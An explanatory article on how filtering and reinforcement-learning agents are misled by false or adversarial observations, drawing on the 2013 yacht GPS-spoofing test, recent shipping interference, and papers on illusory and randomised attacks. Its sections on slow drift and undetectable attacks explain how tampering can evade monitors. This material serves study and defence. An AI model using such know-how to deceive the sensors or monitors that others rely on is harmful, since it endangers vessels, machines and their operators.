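Suppose an agent tracks how far a boat is to one side of its planned line, in metres. Its belief has mean m and variance P. Between fixes, wind and waves push the boat sideways at random, which adds a variance of Q. The prediction step therefore leaves the mean where it is, apart from any steering the agent knows about, and widens the belief:

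P̄ = P + Q

A fix y then arrives from a sensor whose errors have variance R. The agent updates with

K = P̄ / (P̄ + R)

m′ = m + K(y − m)

P′ = (1 − K)P̄

The difference y − m is the surprise, which engineers call the innovation. The gain K is the share of the surprise that the agent adds to its estimate. K is close to 1 if the sensor is much more accurate than the prediction, and close to 0 if the sensor is much less accurate.

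The fix y changes the new mean but not the gain or the new variance, so an agent could work out all its future variances before leaving port. Unlike an agent in the two-state problems, which becomes less sure when a report contradicts its belief, an agent with a Kalman filter becomes more certain after every fix, even one that puts the boat on the wrong side of an island.

### One false fix

Let the motion variance Q be 1 and the sensor variance R be 2. After enough fixes, the agent's variance settles at P = 1. Prediction raises it to 2, the gain is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, and the update brings the variance back to 1. If the model is right, surprises have a variance of 2 + 2 = 4, so their standard deviation is 2.

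A common safeguard is to reject any fix whose surprise exceeds three standard deviations, here 6 metres. Only about one genuine fix in 370 fails this test. A fix that is wrong by 5 metres produces an average surprise of 5 metres and, with ordinary noise, passes 69% of the time. It then moves the estimate by 2.5 metres, which is 2.5 of the agent's own standard deviations, although the agent would assign a probability of only about 1% to being at least that far off.

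If the following fixes are correct, each one halves the error, so four of them reduce it to 0.16 metres. As with the hot or cold machine, an isolated false observation doesn't matter for long when the filter gives older observations less and less weight.

### False fixes that continue

Now suppose every fix is wrong by the same 5 metres. The agent's average error after each fix is half its previous error plus half of 5, so it approaches 5. The surprise also shrinks, because the agent compares each false fix with a prediction that earlier false fixes have already shifted. The table compares this constant offset with one that starts at 0.5 metres and grows by 0.5 metres with every fix.

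| Fix | Constant offset: average surprise | Constant offset: average error | Growing offset: average surprise | Growing offset: average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 4.84 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 49.50 |

A test on surprises can catch the constant offset only in the first few fixes. By the tenth, the agent's position estimate includes the full offset, and the surprises look normal.

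The growing offset keeps producing surprise, but it raises the average surprise by only 1 metre, half a standard deviation. The three-sigma test therefore triggers about once in 155 fixes instead of once in 370. By the 155th fix, the average error is 77 metres, while the agent's stated standard deviation is still 1 metre.

A better test would average many surprises, since those from genuine fixes cancel out. If the agent happened to start averaging when the offset began to grow, the average would typically reach three standard deviations after 36 fixes, when the estimate would be 17.5 metres off. But this test does worse against slower drift. If the offset grows by 0.1 metres per fix, the average takes about 900 fixes to reach three standard deviations, and by then the error is about 90 metres.

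Many filters also estimate velocity, which makes steady drift even harder to notice. The agent gradually attributes the changing offset to the boat's motion, and the average surprise falls back to zero. In principle, false fixes can have exactly the distribution that the model predicts, and then no test on the fixes alone can detect them.

### The posterior influence function

Filters can be compared by how much a single false fix can change the agent's belief. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, measure this with the posterior influence function. It is the KL divergence of the belief computed with a contaminated fix from the belief computed with the correct fix in its place. A filter is outlier-robust if this divergence stays below some limit however wrong the contaminated fix is.

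For two Gaussians with the same variance P, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2P. A fix that is wrong by ε moves the mean by Kε, so the influence is

K²ε² / 2P

In the boat example, the influence is ε²/8, so an error of 5 metres gives 3.1 and an error of 50 metres gives a hundred times as much. The influence grows with the square of the error and has no upper limit, so the Kalman filter isn't outlier-robust. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove the same for the general filter with matrices.

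Their alternative is to trust a fix less the more surprising it is. They multiply the log-likelihood of each fix by a weight between 0 and 1, which in a Kalman filter comes to the same thing as dividing the sensor variance R by that weight. This is no longer Bayes' rule, because the agent chooses how much noise to assume after seeing the fix. It belongs to a family of methods called generalised Bayes, which replace the likelihood with some other measure of how badly a state fits the data. One of their weights is

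1 / (1 + (y − m)²/c²)

where c sets how large a surprise has to be before the agent starts to discount it. The next table applies this weight to the boat with c = 4. It assumes that the correct fix would have matched the prediction exactly.

| Error in the fix | Kalman: estimate moves by | Kalman: influence | Weighted: estimate moves by | Weighted: stated variance | Weighted: influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
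| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 0.74 | 1.93 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 312.5 | 0.32 | 1.99 | 0.20 |

Starting from its usual belief, the weighted agent never moves its estimate by more than 1.41 metres in response to one fix. The influence peaks at about 1.05, for an error of around 6 metres, and then falls. It stays above zero because an agent that ignores a fix also loses the information a correct one would have given it. The stated variance rises towards 2, its value before the fix, so this agent does become less confident when a fix looks wrong.

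Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that the influence is bounded for any weight that is itself bounded and shrinks fast enough as the fix gets more extreme. An all-or-nothing weight also meets these conditions. With this weight, the filter uses a fix unchanged if the surprise is below a threshold and discards it otherwise, much like the three-sigma test.

### How the weighted filter performs

Duran-Martin and colleagues tried both kinds of weight on three problems. In the first problem, an object moves across a plane for 1,000 steps, and the filter estimates its position and velocity. They corrupted the measurements in two ways and simulated 500 runs of each. In one, the noise was usually moderate but occasionally enormous. In the other, 5% of measurements were centred on twice the object's true coordinates.

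Both weighted filters tracked the object more closely than the Kalman filter in both settings. The comparison also included two older robust filters, one that estimates whether each measurement is an outlier and one that keeps re-estimating the sensor's noise. Neither did much better than the Kalman filter with the heavy-tailed noise, and only the first handled the doubled coordinates well. The older filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long to run as the Kalman filter, while the weighted filters took no longer.

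In the second problem, the hidden state is the weights of a small neural network, and the filter learns them from data in which 10% of the target values are random numbers between −50 and 50. Only the weighted filters were both faster and more accurate than ordinary gradient descent. The third problem is a simplified model of the atmosphere with 100 variables, where each reading has a one in 1,000 chance of coming out as exactly 100. The weighted filters were less sensitive to the choice of threshold than a competing filter that clips large prediction errors.

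The comparison is somewhat generous to all the robust methods. Duran-Martin and colleagues set thresholds like c by minimising the error on the first run of each experiment, and in the tracking problem this requires knowing the object's true position. They also note that the filter requires known noise variances and isn't robust to sudden changes in the state itself. If a boat swerves, the first correct fixes afterwards look like outliers.

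Duran-Martin's (2025) thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, combines the weighted update with a method for detecting changes in the process that generates the data. Without the weighting, the detector treats outliers as changes and divides the data into too many segments. The thesis also applies the weighting to a moving average of daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 2019 to 2024, a series with erroneous entries in early 2021 and early 2023.

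### Why down-weighting doesn't stop slow drift

Most of the corrupted measurements in these experiments are isolated and far from the truth. The posterior influence function describes this case, since it measures the effect of replacing one fix when all the earlier ones are correct. A bound on that effect doesn't limit the combined effect of a hundred false fixes.

With the growing offset, the average surprise is about 1 metre, and a fix with that surprise gets a weight of 0.94. An honest fix with a typical surprise of 2 metres gets only 0.8. The weighted agent therefore does not single out the drifting fixes, and its estimate follows them almost as closely as the Kalman filter's does. Lowering c until a surprise of 1 metre gets a small weight would make the agent discount most honest fixes too.

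Robust filters can also make recovery slower. Suppose the drift has pulled the estimate 50 metres off and the fixes then become correct again. Each correct fix is 50 metres from the prediction, so it looks like an outlier. If we ignore random noise, the Kalman filter halves the error with each fix and gets it below 1 metre in six fixes, while the weighted filter needs about 25.

An agent that rejects fixes outright does worse. Each rejection adds 1 to its variance, which slightly widens the three-sigma limit, but without noise the limit would take 274 rejections to reach 50 metres. In practice, noise would probably let a fix through sooner. Duran-Martin and colleagues' all-or-nothing weight compares the surprise with the sensor's noise alone, so its limit would never widen, and the agent could keep rejecting correct fixes for a very long time. A similar effect may explain why that version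 occasionally made very large errors when 5% of the measurements had doubled coordinates.

### A yacht in the Mediterranean

Satellite-navigation spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals so that a receiver reports a false position. Jamming drowns out the real signals, and the crew can usually see that the receiver has lost its position. In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tested the effects of spoofing aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, at the invitation of those on board. Bhatti and Humphreys describe the test in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*.

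The reported position drifted slowly to one side of the planned route. The captain made small corrections to bring it back, as he would for an ocean current, and kept the reported position within 200 metres of the route throughout. But the yacht had been on course to begin with, so each correction took it further from the route. By the last stage the yacht was sailing parallel to the route, about 700 metres away.

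The same thing would happen to the boat in the worked example. If the agent steers to keep its estimate on the line, the boat ends up off the line by the amount of the estimate's error. PBS's *Researchers Steer Off Course With Power of GPS Spoofing* reports that no alarm went off and that the autopilot made the corrections. Bhatti and Humphreys say the captain made them, but the difference hardly affects the result, since a person and an autopilot both steer by the reported position.

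Bhatti and Humphreys also designed a detector, a Kalman filter that predicts the ship's position from its compass and its speed through the water, with the current as part of the hidden state. At regular intervals the detector compares the prediction with a satellite fix, squares the difference and divides by the expected variance. If the result is too large, it raises an alarm.

If the interval between tests is short, a drifting position changes too little to look surprising, but if it is long, the ship may be in danger before the next test. For a ship that must stay within 3 kilometres of its route, and a crew that will accept one false alarm a month, the best interval was about 100 minutes. Even then, the worst-case drift had a 67% chance of going undetected until the ship was past its limit. That chance is close to zero if the ship has 7 kilometres of room, but above 90% if it has 400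 metres or less.

They then ran the detector on the yacht data in five series of tests, each with a different starting time and a test every 250 seconds. In the first stage, when the drift was slow, none of the five series raised an alarm before the yacht was 200 metres off its route, the limit they had set. In the next stage the drift was four times as fast, and four of the five raised an alarm before the error reached 700 metres. One weakness of this test is that the yacht's speed log was broken, so they had to assume a constant speed of 15 knots.

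The slow stage is so hard to detect because a real current also makes a ship's fixes drift away from the position predicted from its compass and speed, and the filter has to allow for that drift. In UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), Humphreys says he hadn't realised "how difficult it is to detect this attack". He and Bhatti doubt that any detector using only the usual navigation sensors could reliably catch a slow drift in time.

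Comparing radar echoes with charted coastlines and buoys considerably improves detection of false fixes, but the two often line up badly even in normal conditions, and many crews don't trust the comparison. Bhatti and Humphreys recommend adding receivers that check the signals themselves, for example with two antennas.

A drifting position can mislead a crew without any attacker. Bhatti and Humphreys recount the case of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the unit began extrapolating its position from compass and speed. Nobody on the bridge noticed, and the displayed position drifted 31 kilometres from the real one. The crew misidentified one buoy, disregarded the absence of another, and ran aground near Nantucket. Shaw (2025) writes in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* that mariners find the precise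 position on an electronic chart compelling even when they already suspect an error.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations had received several reports of GPS interference in the area, some of it lasting hours, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) attributes the grounding to spoofing and shows the ship's true track beside a false one. The ship was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. The tracks are good evidence of false positions, but they don't show what the crew believed or which steering decisions resulted from those beliefs.

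Much of the recent interference is easy to notice. The maritime analytics company Windward put the average jump in ships' reported positions at 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, according to gCaptain. On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, radioed reports of GPS outages within an hour. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) shows the track of one container ship whose reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. In its minutes, the port's harbour safety committee named "a GPS testing event as the likely cause".

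All the affected ships reached port safely. The night was clear, the largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, and a crew that sees a reported speed of 100 knots knows not to steer by that position. Haley and Goward still consider the event dangerous, because several of the ships were close together in a traffic lane at the time.

Raymaker and colleagues measured how common such interference is. They collected the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025, and ran a Kalman filter on each ship's track. The filter assumes a ship keeps its speed and heading between reports, and flags any position more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. Two further checks flag positions on land and speeds above 60 knots. The researchers then looked for places where many ships had sustained anomalies at the same time, since a faulty transmitter would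 affect only one ship.

They found 31 such places, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was the part of the Red Sea where the *MSC Antonia* later ran aground. That area already had the same pattern of false positions in January 2025. Another was the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the 2026 Iran war brought widespread interference to the Persian Gulf.

Comparing ships adds information that a single ship's filter doesn't have, but the survey can find only interference that produces implausible movement. Raymaker and colleagues chose a limit of 5 kilometres because ordinary errors and timing problems would exceed a much smaller one. The yacht in the Mediterranean was never more than about 700 metres from its route, and its reported track looked like that of a ship holding its course.

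## Observations chosen by an adversary

An attacker who spoofs a ship's satellite signals can choose the false positions based on the ship's real position and how its crew steers. Most of the corruption in the earlier examples wasn't tailored to the agent this way. Zhang and Zhu's Prob kernel, for instance, falsifies tiger reports at the same rate whatever the agent believes, so many of the false reports come when they can't change what the agent does.

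Suppose instead that an adversary knows where the tiger is, sees each report before the agent does, and knows that the agent opens a door once one side leads by two reports. With honest reports, the agent opens the tiger's door in 3% of games. The adversary waits until the wrong side leads by one, then falsifies the next report if it is true. This takes only about one falsification every seven games, but raises the rate to 17%. The same number of falsifications at random moments would raise it to only 6%. If the adversary is willing to falsify up to two reports per game, it can make the agent open the tiger's door every time.

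### Steering a robot to a decoy

Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, study an adversary that must choose all its falsehoods in advance. An intruding robot navigates towards a protected area using beacons of different colours. The defender knows the robot's strategy and, before the robot sets out, can make one beacon show another's colour. Each change uses part of a fixed budget. The defender wants the robot to end up at a decoy, such as a cell with a guard tower.

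The robot uses a finite-state controller with a fixed set of memory nodes instead of an explicit Bayesian belief. The current node and the latest observation determine the robot's next action and next node. For example, a node might record which beacon the robot passed last.

This makes it easy to calculate how well a given relabelling works. Let s be the true state and n the controller's current node. Each step goes as follows:

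1. The world produces the observation that belongs to s, and the relabelling replaces it with another.
2. The controller looks up the action a and the next node n′ for this altered observation.
3. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).

The next pair (s′, n′) depends only on the current pair, so the pairs form a Markov chain. The probability z of eventually reaching the decoy is 1 at the decoy itself, and everywhere else it satisfies

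z(s, n) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) z(s′, n′)

This gives one linear equation per pair, and a computer can solve these equations together quickly. For a Bayesian agent, one could replace the node with the agent's belief, but there might then be infinitely many pairs.

Finding the best relabelling is much harder. Rahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, in which one has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In their construction, each room represents an item, and the robot enters a room at random with probability proportional to the item's value. The robot leaves safely if it sees the room's own colour, but goes to the decoy if it sees a certain other colour. The penalty for showing that other colour in a room equals the item's weight. Choosing rooms to relabel is therefore equivalent to choosing items to pack,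 so a fast method for every relabelling problem would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

This hardness gives the robot little protection in practice. Rahmani and colleagues express the problem as a mixed integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible relabelling, and give it to a standard solver. They ran it on grids of up to 45 by 45 cells, where the program had more than 1.6 million variables.

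The main example is a five-by-five grid with seven sensors and a hazard in the centre, which serves as the decoy. The robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time.

| Budget | Chance that the robot enters the hazard |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.862 |
| 4 or more | 0.864 |

The first change causes nearly all of the damage. It affects a sensor where the robot should keep going east, and makes the robot turn north towards the hazard.

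A robot with an explicit belief might do better here. In this model each cell always produces the same observation, so a robot with a known starting cell can rule out a signal from a sensor it couldn't have reached yet. If it received that signal anyway, the denominator in Bayes' rule would be zero. The robot could then detect that something was wrong, even though it couldn't determine its location. The finite-state controller has an action for every combination of node and observation, so it would continue without detecting the problem.

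### Attacks that look normal

A more careful adversary would avoid observations the agent could recognise as abnormal. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) works out how much harm is possible under this restriction. Its adversary sees the true state and the agent's history of observations and actions, and chooses each observation the agent receives. The agent can test its history for signs of tampering, but it has no reliable reward signal while in use.

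They compare two probability distributions over the agent's whole history of observations and actions, one without the attack and one with it. An ε-illusory attack is the most harmful attack that satisfies

KL(normal histories ‖ attacked histories) ≤ ε

This limits every possible test on the history, including the surprise tests that navigation filters use. If a test raises a false alarm with probability α and detects the attack with probability D, then

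α log(α / D) + (1 − α) log((1 − α) / (1 − D)) ≤ ε

For example, if ε is 0.1, a test with a 3% false alarm rate can detect at most 17% of attacks. But the divergences add up over separate games, and after 50 such games the limit on detection rises above 99%. If ε is zero, D must equal α, so the test raises the alarm equally often with and without an attack, no matter how long the agent watches. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

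In their example, the world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. Normally the agent sees the state and picks the action that suits it. The most harmful attack swaps the two observations every time, so the agent always picks the wrong action. But the swap makes state 1 appear two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and after enough games the agent could notice.

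To keep the frequencies normal, the adversary always shows state 2 when the truth is state 1, but shows state 1 only half the time when the truth is state 2. The agent then sees state 1 with the normal probability, ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. It is right only when the truth is state 2 and the adversary shows state 2, which happens one time in three. If the agent ignored its observations and always assumed state 2, it would be right two times in three.

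The effect of a perfect attack therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is initially. If the rarer of two states has probability p, the adversary can make the agent wrong at most 2p of the time without changing the observation frequencies. With p = 0.1, the agent is still right in 80% of games. With p = 0.5, the adversary can make the agent wrong in every game by swapping every observation.

### The inverted tiger

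The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so an adversary can invert every report without changing the statistics at all. Take any series of reports, such as left, left, right. Its overall probability is the average of its probability with the tiger on the left and its probability with the tiger on the right:

½ × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 + ½ × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85

Inverting the reports swaps the two terms without changing their sum. This holds for every series of reports, so the KL divergence is zero, and the agent can't detect the inversion by counting reports, testing for surprises or keeping a complete record. But the agent now opens the tiger's door 97% of the time instead of 3%.

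Two honest reports from the same game agree 74.5% of the time. Inverted reports agree equally often, so the agreement rate can't reveal the inversion. Under the other kernels, the rate is 52% for Prob, 50% for Rand and 100% for Oppo, so a few dozen pairs would be enough to arouse suspicion.

Inversion becomes detectable if the prior is uneven. Suppose the tiger is on the left in 70% of games. The first report of a game should then point left 64% of the time, but inversion reduces this to 36%. To avoid detection, the adversary would have to leave the reports in some games unchanged, as in the example with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

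### Detection by software and by people

In the 2024 version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on agents that control four simulated machines: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, a running robot and a hopping robot. They compared the attacks with SA-MDP, which learns to do as much damage as it can and doesn't try to hide. They also used a detector that looked for observations that didn't follow from the previous ones, and set it to flag about 3% of normal episodes.

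The table shows the agent's average reward, followed by the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Running robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
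| Hopping robot | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attack needs no training. The adversary starts by showing the agent a mirror image of the machine's true starting position, which is just as likely as the real one. It then ignores the real machine and shows the agent a simulation that responds correctly to the agent's actions. The agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over. This attack requires an accurate simulator and complete control over what the agent sees.

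The ε-illusory results show that the attack evades this particular detector, but they are weaker evidence about the theoretical limit. KL divergence between whole histories is very hard to estimate, so the adversary trained on a substitute, the average gap between what it showed the agent and what the normal dynamics would have produced. On two of the tasks, the detector flagged attacked episodes less often than normal ones, so a detector that also flagged suspiciously regular histories might do better.

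Ten graduate students then watched short clips of the pendulum and the pole, and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They rejected 81% of the clips with the SA-MDP attack, 32% of those with the illusory attack, and 34% of those with no attack. With so few participants and so many false alarms, the study couldn't have detected a small difference between illusory and normal clips.

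Another possible defence is to make the agent less sensitive to its observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds noise to observations so that small alterations matter less, and adversarial training, in which the agent learns alongside an attacker. They scored attacks from 0 for no harm to 100% for the greatest harm any attack achieved. When the SA-MDP attack could alter observations by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, smoothing reduced its score from 85% to 50%, and adversarial training reduced it to 75%. With a limit of 0.2, both defences helped less. Smoothing reduced the score from 87% to 72%, and adversarial training reduced it to 79%. In an earlier version of the paper, they also tested the defences against a learned illusory attack with the 0.2 limit. Smoothing reduced that attack's score from 67% to 59%, and adversarial training reduced it to 65%.

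### Randomised attacks

An agent that learns its tiger reports are inverted can reverse them. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that any fixed alteration may have this weakness, and propose that the adversary randomise its alterations.

In one example, one side sends out drones to learn whether the other has a strong air defence. The two possibilities are equally likely. If the defender has one, it tosses a coin to decide whether to use it against the drones. If it doesn't, it tosses a coin to decide whether to borrow one. The drones meet resistance half the time in either case, so the attacker learns nothing, even if it knows the defender's strategy.

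Lu and colleagues mainly consider attacks during training, when the agent is learning how its world behaves. They assume that each possible world has its own best policy, and that any other policy loses more than some amount g there. However the agent defends itself, its expected loss is then at least

g × Pₑ

where Pₑ is the probability that the best possible guess about the world is wrong. In the drone example Pₑ is ½. A limited budget may force the adversary to reveal some information, which lowers Pₑ and with it the guaranteed loss. One cheap way to carry out the attack is to choose a random permutation of the states before training and apply it to everything the agent observes.

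Lu and colleagues contrast this with illusory attacks, which are designed to escape notice. In the tiger problem, an adversary can have both advantages by tossing a coin before each game to decide whether to invert all of that game's reports or none. The next table gives average returns, again with a penalty of 20 for meeting the tiger.

| Adversary's rule | Naive agent | Informed agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
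| Never invert | +6.41 | +6.41 |
| Invert every game | −21.78 | +6.41 |
| Toss a coin before each game | −7.68 | −5.00 |

The reports have the same statistics in all three rows. Inverting the reports in every game harms the naive agent most but does not harm an informed one. With the coin, the reports contain no information about the tiger, so the informed agent opens a door without listening, as it did under Rand. It can't learn from earlier games either, because the adversary tosses the coin again each game. An adversary that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces therefore has to choose between harming the naive agent more and making the reports useless to the informed agent.

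### Agents with memory, and adversaries with less information

A single false report does little lasting harm to the tiger agent's belief. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for DreamerV3, an agent that learns to act from images. DreamerV3 has no explicit probabilities over states, but it keeps an internal summary of what it has seen and updates it with every frame. The paper found that this summary weakens the effect of alterations that change from one frame to the next.

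Their attack therefore pushes in a consistent direction. They first calculate which pixel changes most reduce the agent's estimate of its future reward. From these changes they extract 32 patterns, each made up of 12,288 pixel values, which they combine smoothly over time. In a simulated walking task, the attack reduced the reward by 26%, compared with 23% for an older method that applies the same alteration to every frame and under 2% for a method that attacks each frame separately. Persistence seems to account for most of the effect, as it did with the slowly drifting position fixes.

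Wang and colleagues assume that the adversary has complete access to the agent's neural network. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the adversary has only recordings of the task performed safely, which may come from a different controller. It uses them to build a substitute for the agent and a model of the safety limits, then searches for harmful alterations to observations by testing them on these models. It doesn't need to query the real agent beforehand. Keeping a robot's software secret may therefore not prevent an adversary from tailoring observations to the robot's policy.

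### Evidence the adversary doesn't control

The impossibility results apply only to evidence that passes through the adversary. The inverted tiger agent can't learn anything from its reports, but it learns a great deal by opening a door. Meeting the tiger is 32 times as likely with inverted reports as with honest ones. If the agent initially gives inversion a probability of one in a thousand, meeting the tiger in each of its first two games raises that probability to about one half, and meeting it again in the third raises it to 97%.

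The agent loses 20 points per encounter to get this evidence, which arrives too late if the first mistake is fatal. A naive agent can't use it at all, because its model doesn't include inversion as a possibility. Franzmeyer and colleagues leave outcomes out of their analysis partly because rewards are often rare or delayed, and the damage may be done before they arrive.

A trusted sensor, even a poor one, can reveal the attack without any such loss. Suppose the agent can also smell the tiger, and its nose is right 65% of the time. Its nose will agree with the reports 60.5% of the time if they are honest and 39.5% of the time if they are inverted. At one comparison per game, the agent needs about 77 games on average for the evidence to favour inversion by 1,000 to 1. It could make these comparisons without using the reports to choose a door.

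In the earlier version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested trusted sensors by letting a pole-balancing agent see either the cart or the pole without interference. Agents that had trained against an adversary learned to use the trusted signal well, and seeing the pole helped more than seeing the cart. A ship's crew can use its radar in a similar way if the crew trusts it.

An agent can also check its observations by acting. Engineers do this with a watermark, a small random signal added to a machine's controls. If the sensor readings don't respond to the watermark, they may be a recording. This check works against an adversary that replays old data, but not against the perfect illusory attack, which feeds the agent's actions into an accurate simulator that responds to the watermark just as the real machine does. To catch that adversary, the agent would need an action whose effects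 the adversary can't see or can't predict.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an adversary that has to learn its simulator by watching. Their agent normally sees the state exactly, and has learned from honest experience how much total reward to expect after each action in each state. When an adversary replaces the real states with simulated ones, the agent compares its estimates with what follows:

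deviation = estimated value now − reward − γ × estimated value of the next state

The agent averages these deviations separately for each combination of state and action. If its value estimates are off by at most e, an average should settle within (1 + γ)e of zero when there is no attack, so the agent raises an alarm if any average is larger. Errors in the adversary's simulator shift the averages. Let Φ be the smallest such shift over all states and actions. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the agent will eventually detect the attack, without false alarms, if

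Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

For instance, with γ = 0.4 and e = 0.1, the simulator's errors must shift every average by more than 0.28. If the adversary attacks only a fraction of the time, the agent has to multiply Φ by that fraction, so an occasional attack is harder to detect.

Rani and Franceschetti show that the training the agent needs grows in proportion to the time the adversary has spent learning by watching, and that no detector can improve on this proportionality. They confirmed this in a small world with 11 positions, running 1,000 simulated trials for each combination of training times. However, they used a discount factor γ of 0.4, so the agent hardly looked ahead. The training requirement in their theorem contains the factor (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³, which is more than 3,000 times larger at γ = 0.95 than at γ = 0.4.

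The test's rewards are not independent evidence in this analysis, because each reward matches the simulated states rather than the real ones. If the adversary's simulator is exact, Φ is zero and no amount of training will let the agent detect the attack. A reward that depended on the real state, such as which door the tiger is behind, would still expose the attack.

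## Agents that allow for false observations

A naive agent's model leaves out the possibility that its sensor is wrong. A designer can add that possibility to the model, have the agent plan for the worst case, or give it a test that detects when the model has failed. Each of these changes can make the agent do worse when its observations are true.

### Adding the sensor's condition to the hidden state

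Suppose the tiger agent doesn't know whether its sensor is working or inverted, and gives inversion a prior probability of r. The hidden state now has two parts, the tiger's position and the sensor's condition. Let d be the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports, and let R = 0.85/0.15 = 17/3. Bayes' rule gives the four possible states these relative weights:

- Tiger on the left, sensor working: (1 − r)Rᵈ
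- Tiger on the right, sensor working: 1 − r
- Tiger on the left, sensor inverted: r
- Tiger on the right, sensor inverted: rRᵈ

The weights add up to Rᵈ + 1, so the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is

belief = [(1 − r)Rᵈ + r] / (Rᵈ + 1)

If r is below one half, the belief rises with the lead but never exceeds 1 − r, however long the agent listens. The probability of inversion stays at (rRᵈ + r) / (Rᵈ + 1) = r, because inverted reports have the same statistics as honest ones.

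| Lead | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.945 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The ceiling can stop the agent from ever opening a door. With a penalty of 100 and one step left, the agent has to be at least 90% sure before opening one. A lead of two is enough if r is 0.05, but the agent needs a lead of three if r is 0.08, and no lead is enough if r is 0.1 or more.

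The penalty here is 20, and the agent must eventually open a door because the game ends only then. Its average return is 6.41 − 28.19r if it waits for a lead of two, 4.5 − 21r if it acts on a single report, and −5 if it opens a door at once. The agent should therefore wait for a lead of two if r is below 0.27, act on one report if r is between 0.27 and 0.45, and not listen at all if r is between 0.45 and 0.5. An agent that trusts its sensor less should listen less, because each report reduces the return by the same amount but gives less information.

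At r = 0.05 the agent waits for a lead of two, as a naive agent does, so allowing for inversion changes only its stated confidence in a single game. The agent benefits in later games if the fault lasts and it sees what was behind the door. Meeting the tiger once raises the probability of inversion from 0.05 to 0.63, and in the next game the agent listens once and does the opposite of what the report suggests. If it finds the safe door, the probability of inversion falls to 0.0016 and the ceiling on its confidence rises to 0.998.

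An agent can detect some faults from its reports alone. Suppose it assigns a 5% prior probability to its reports being random, then hears the 53 "left" and 47 "right" reports that made the naive agent nearly certain of "left". Its odds in favor of the reports being random rise to more than 200 billion to 1, and its belief about the tiger stays at one half.

But the designer has to anticipate the fault. If the model includes inversion but not random reports, a long series of random reports usually leads the agent to assign a probability of nearly 1 − r to one door, and that door is wrong half the time.

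### A digital twin with faulty sensors

*Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) uses a similar hidden variable. A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a machine and predicts its behaviour. The hidden variable here is the twin's condition, which is always one of four: normal, noisy sensor, changed machine dynamics or drifting sensor. A classifier infers the condition from the twin's prediction errors, and the agent treats the resulting label as its observation.

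The classifier recognises drift 99.6% of the time, but it labels a noisy sensor as normal 79% of the time. Because it also labels a normal twin as normal 99.5% of the time, a "normal" label lowers the odds that the sensor is noisy by only about a fifth. An agent that assumed the labels were correct would usually leave a noisy sensor alone.

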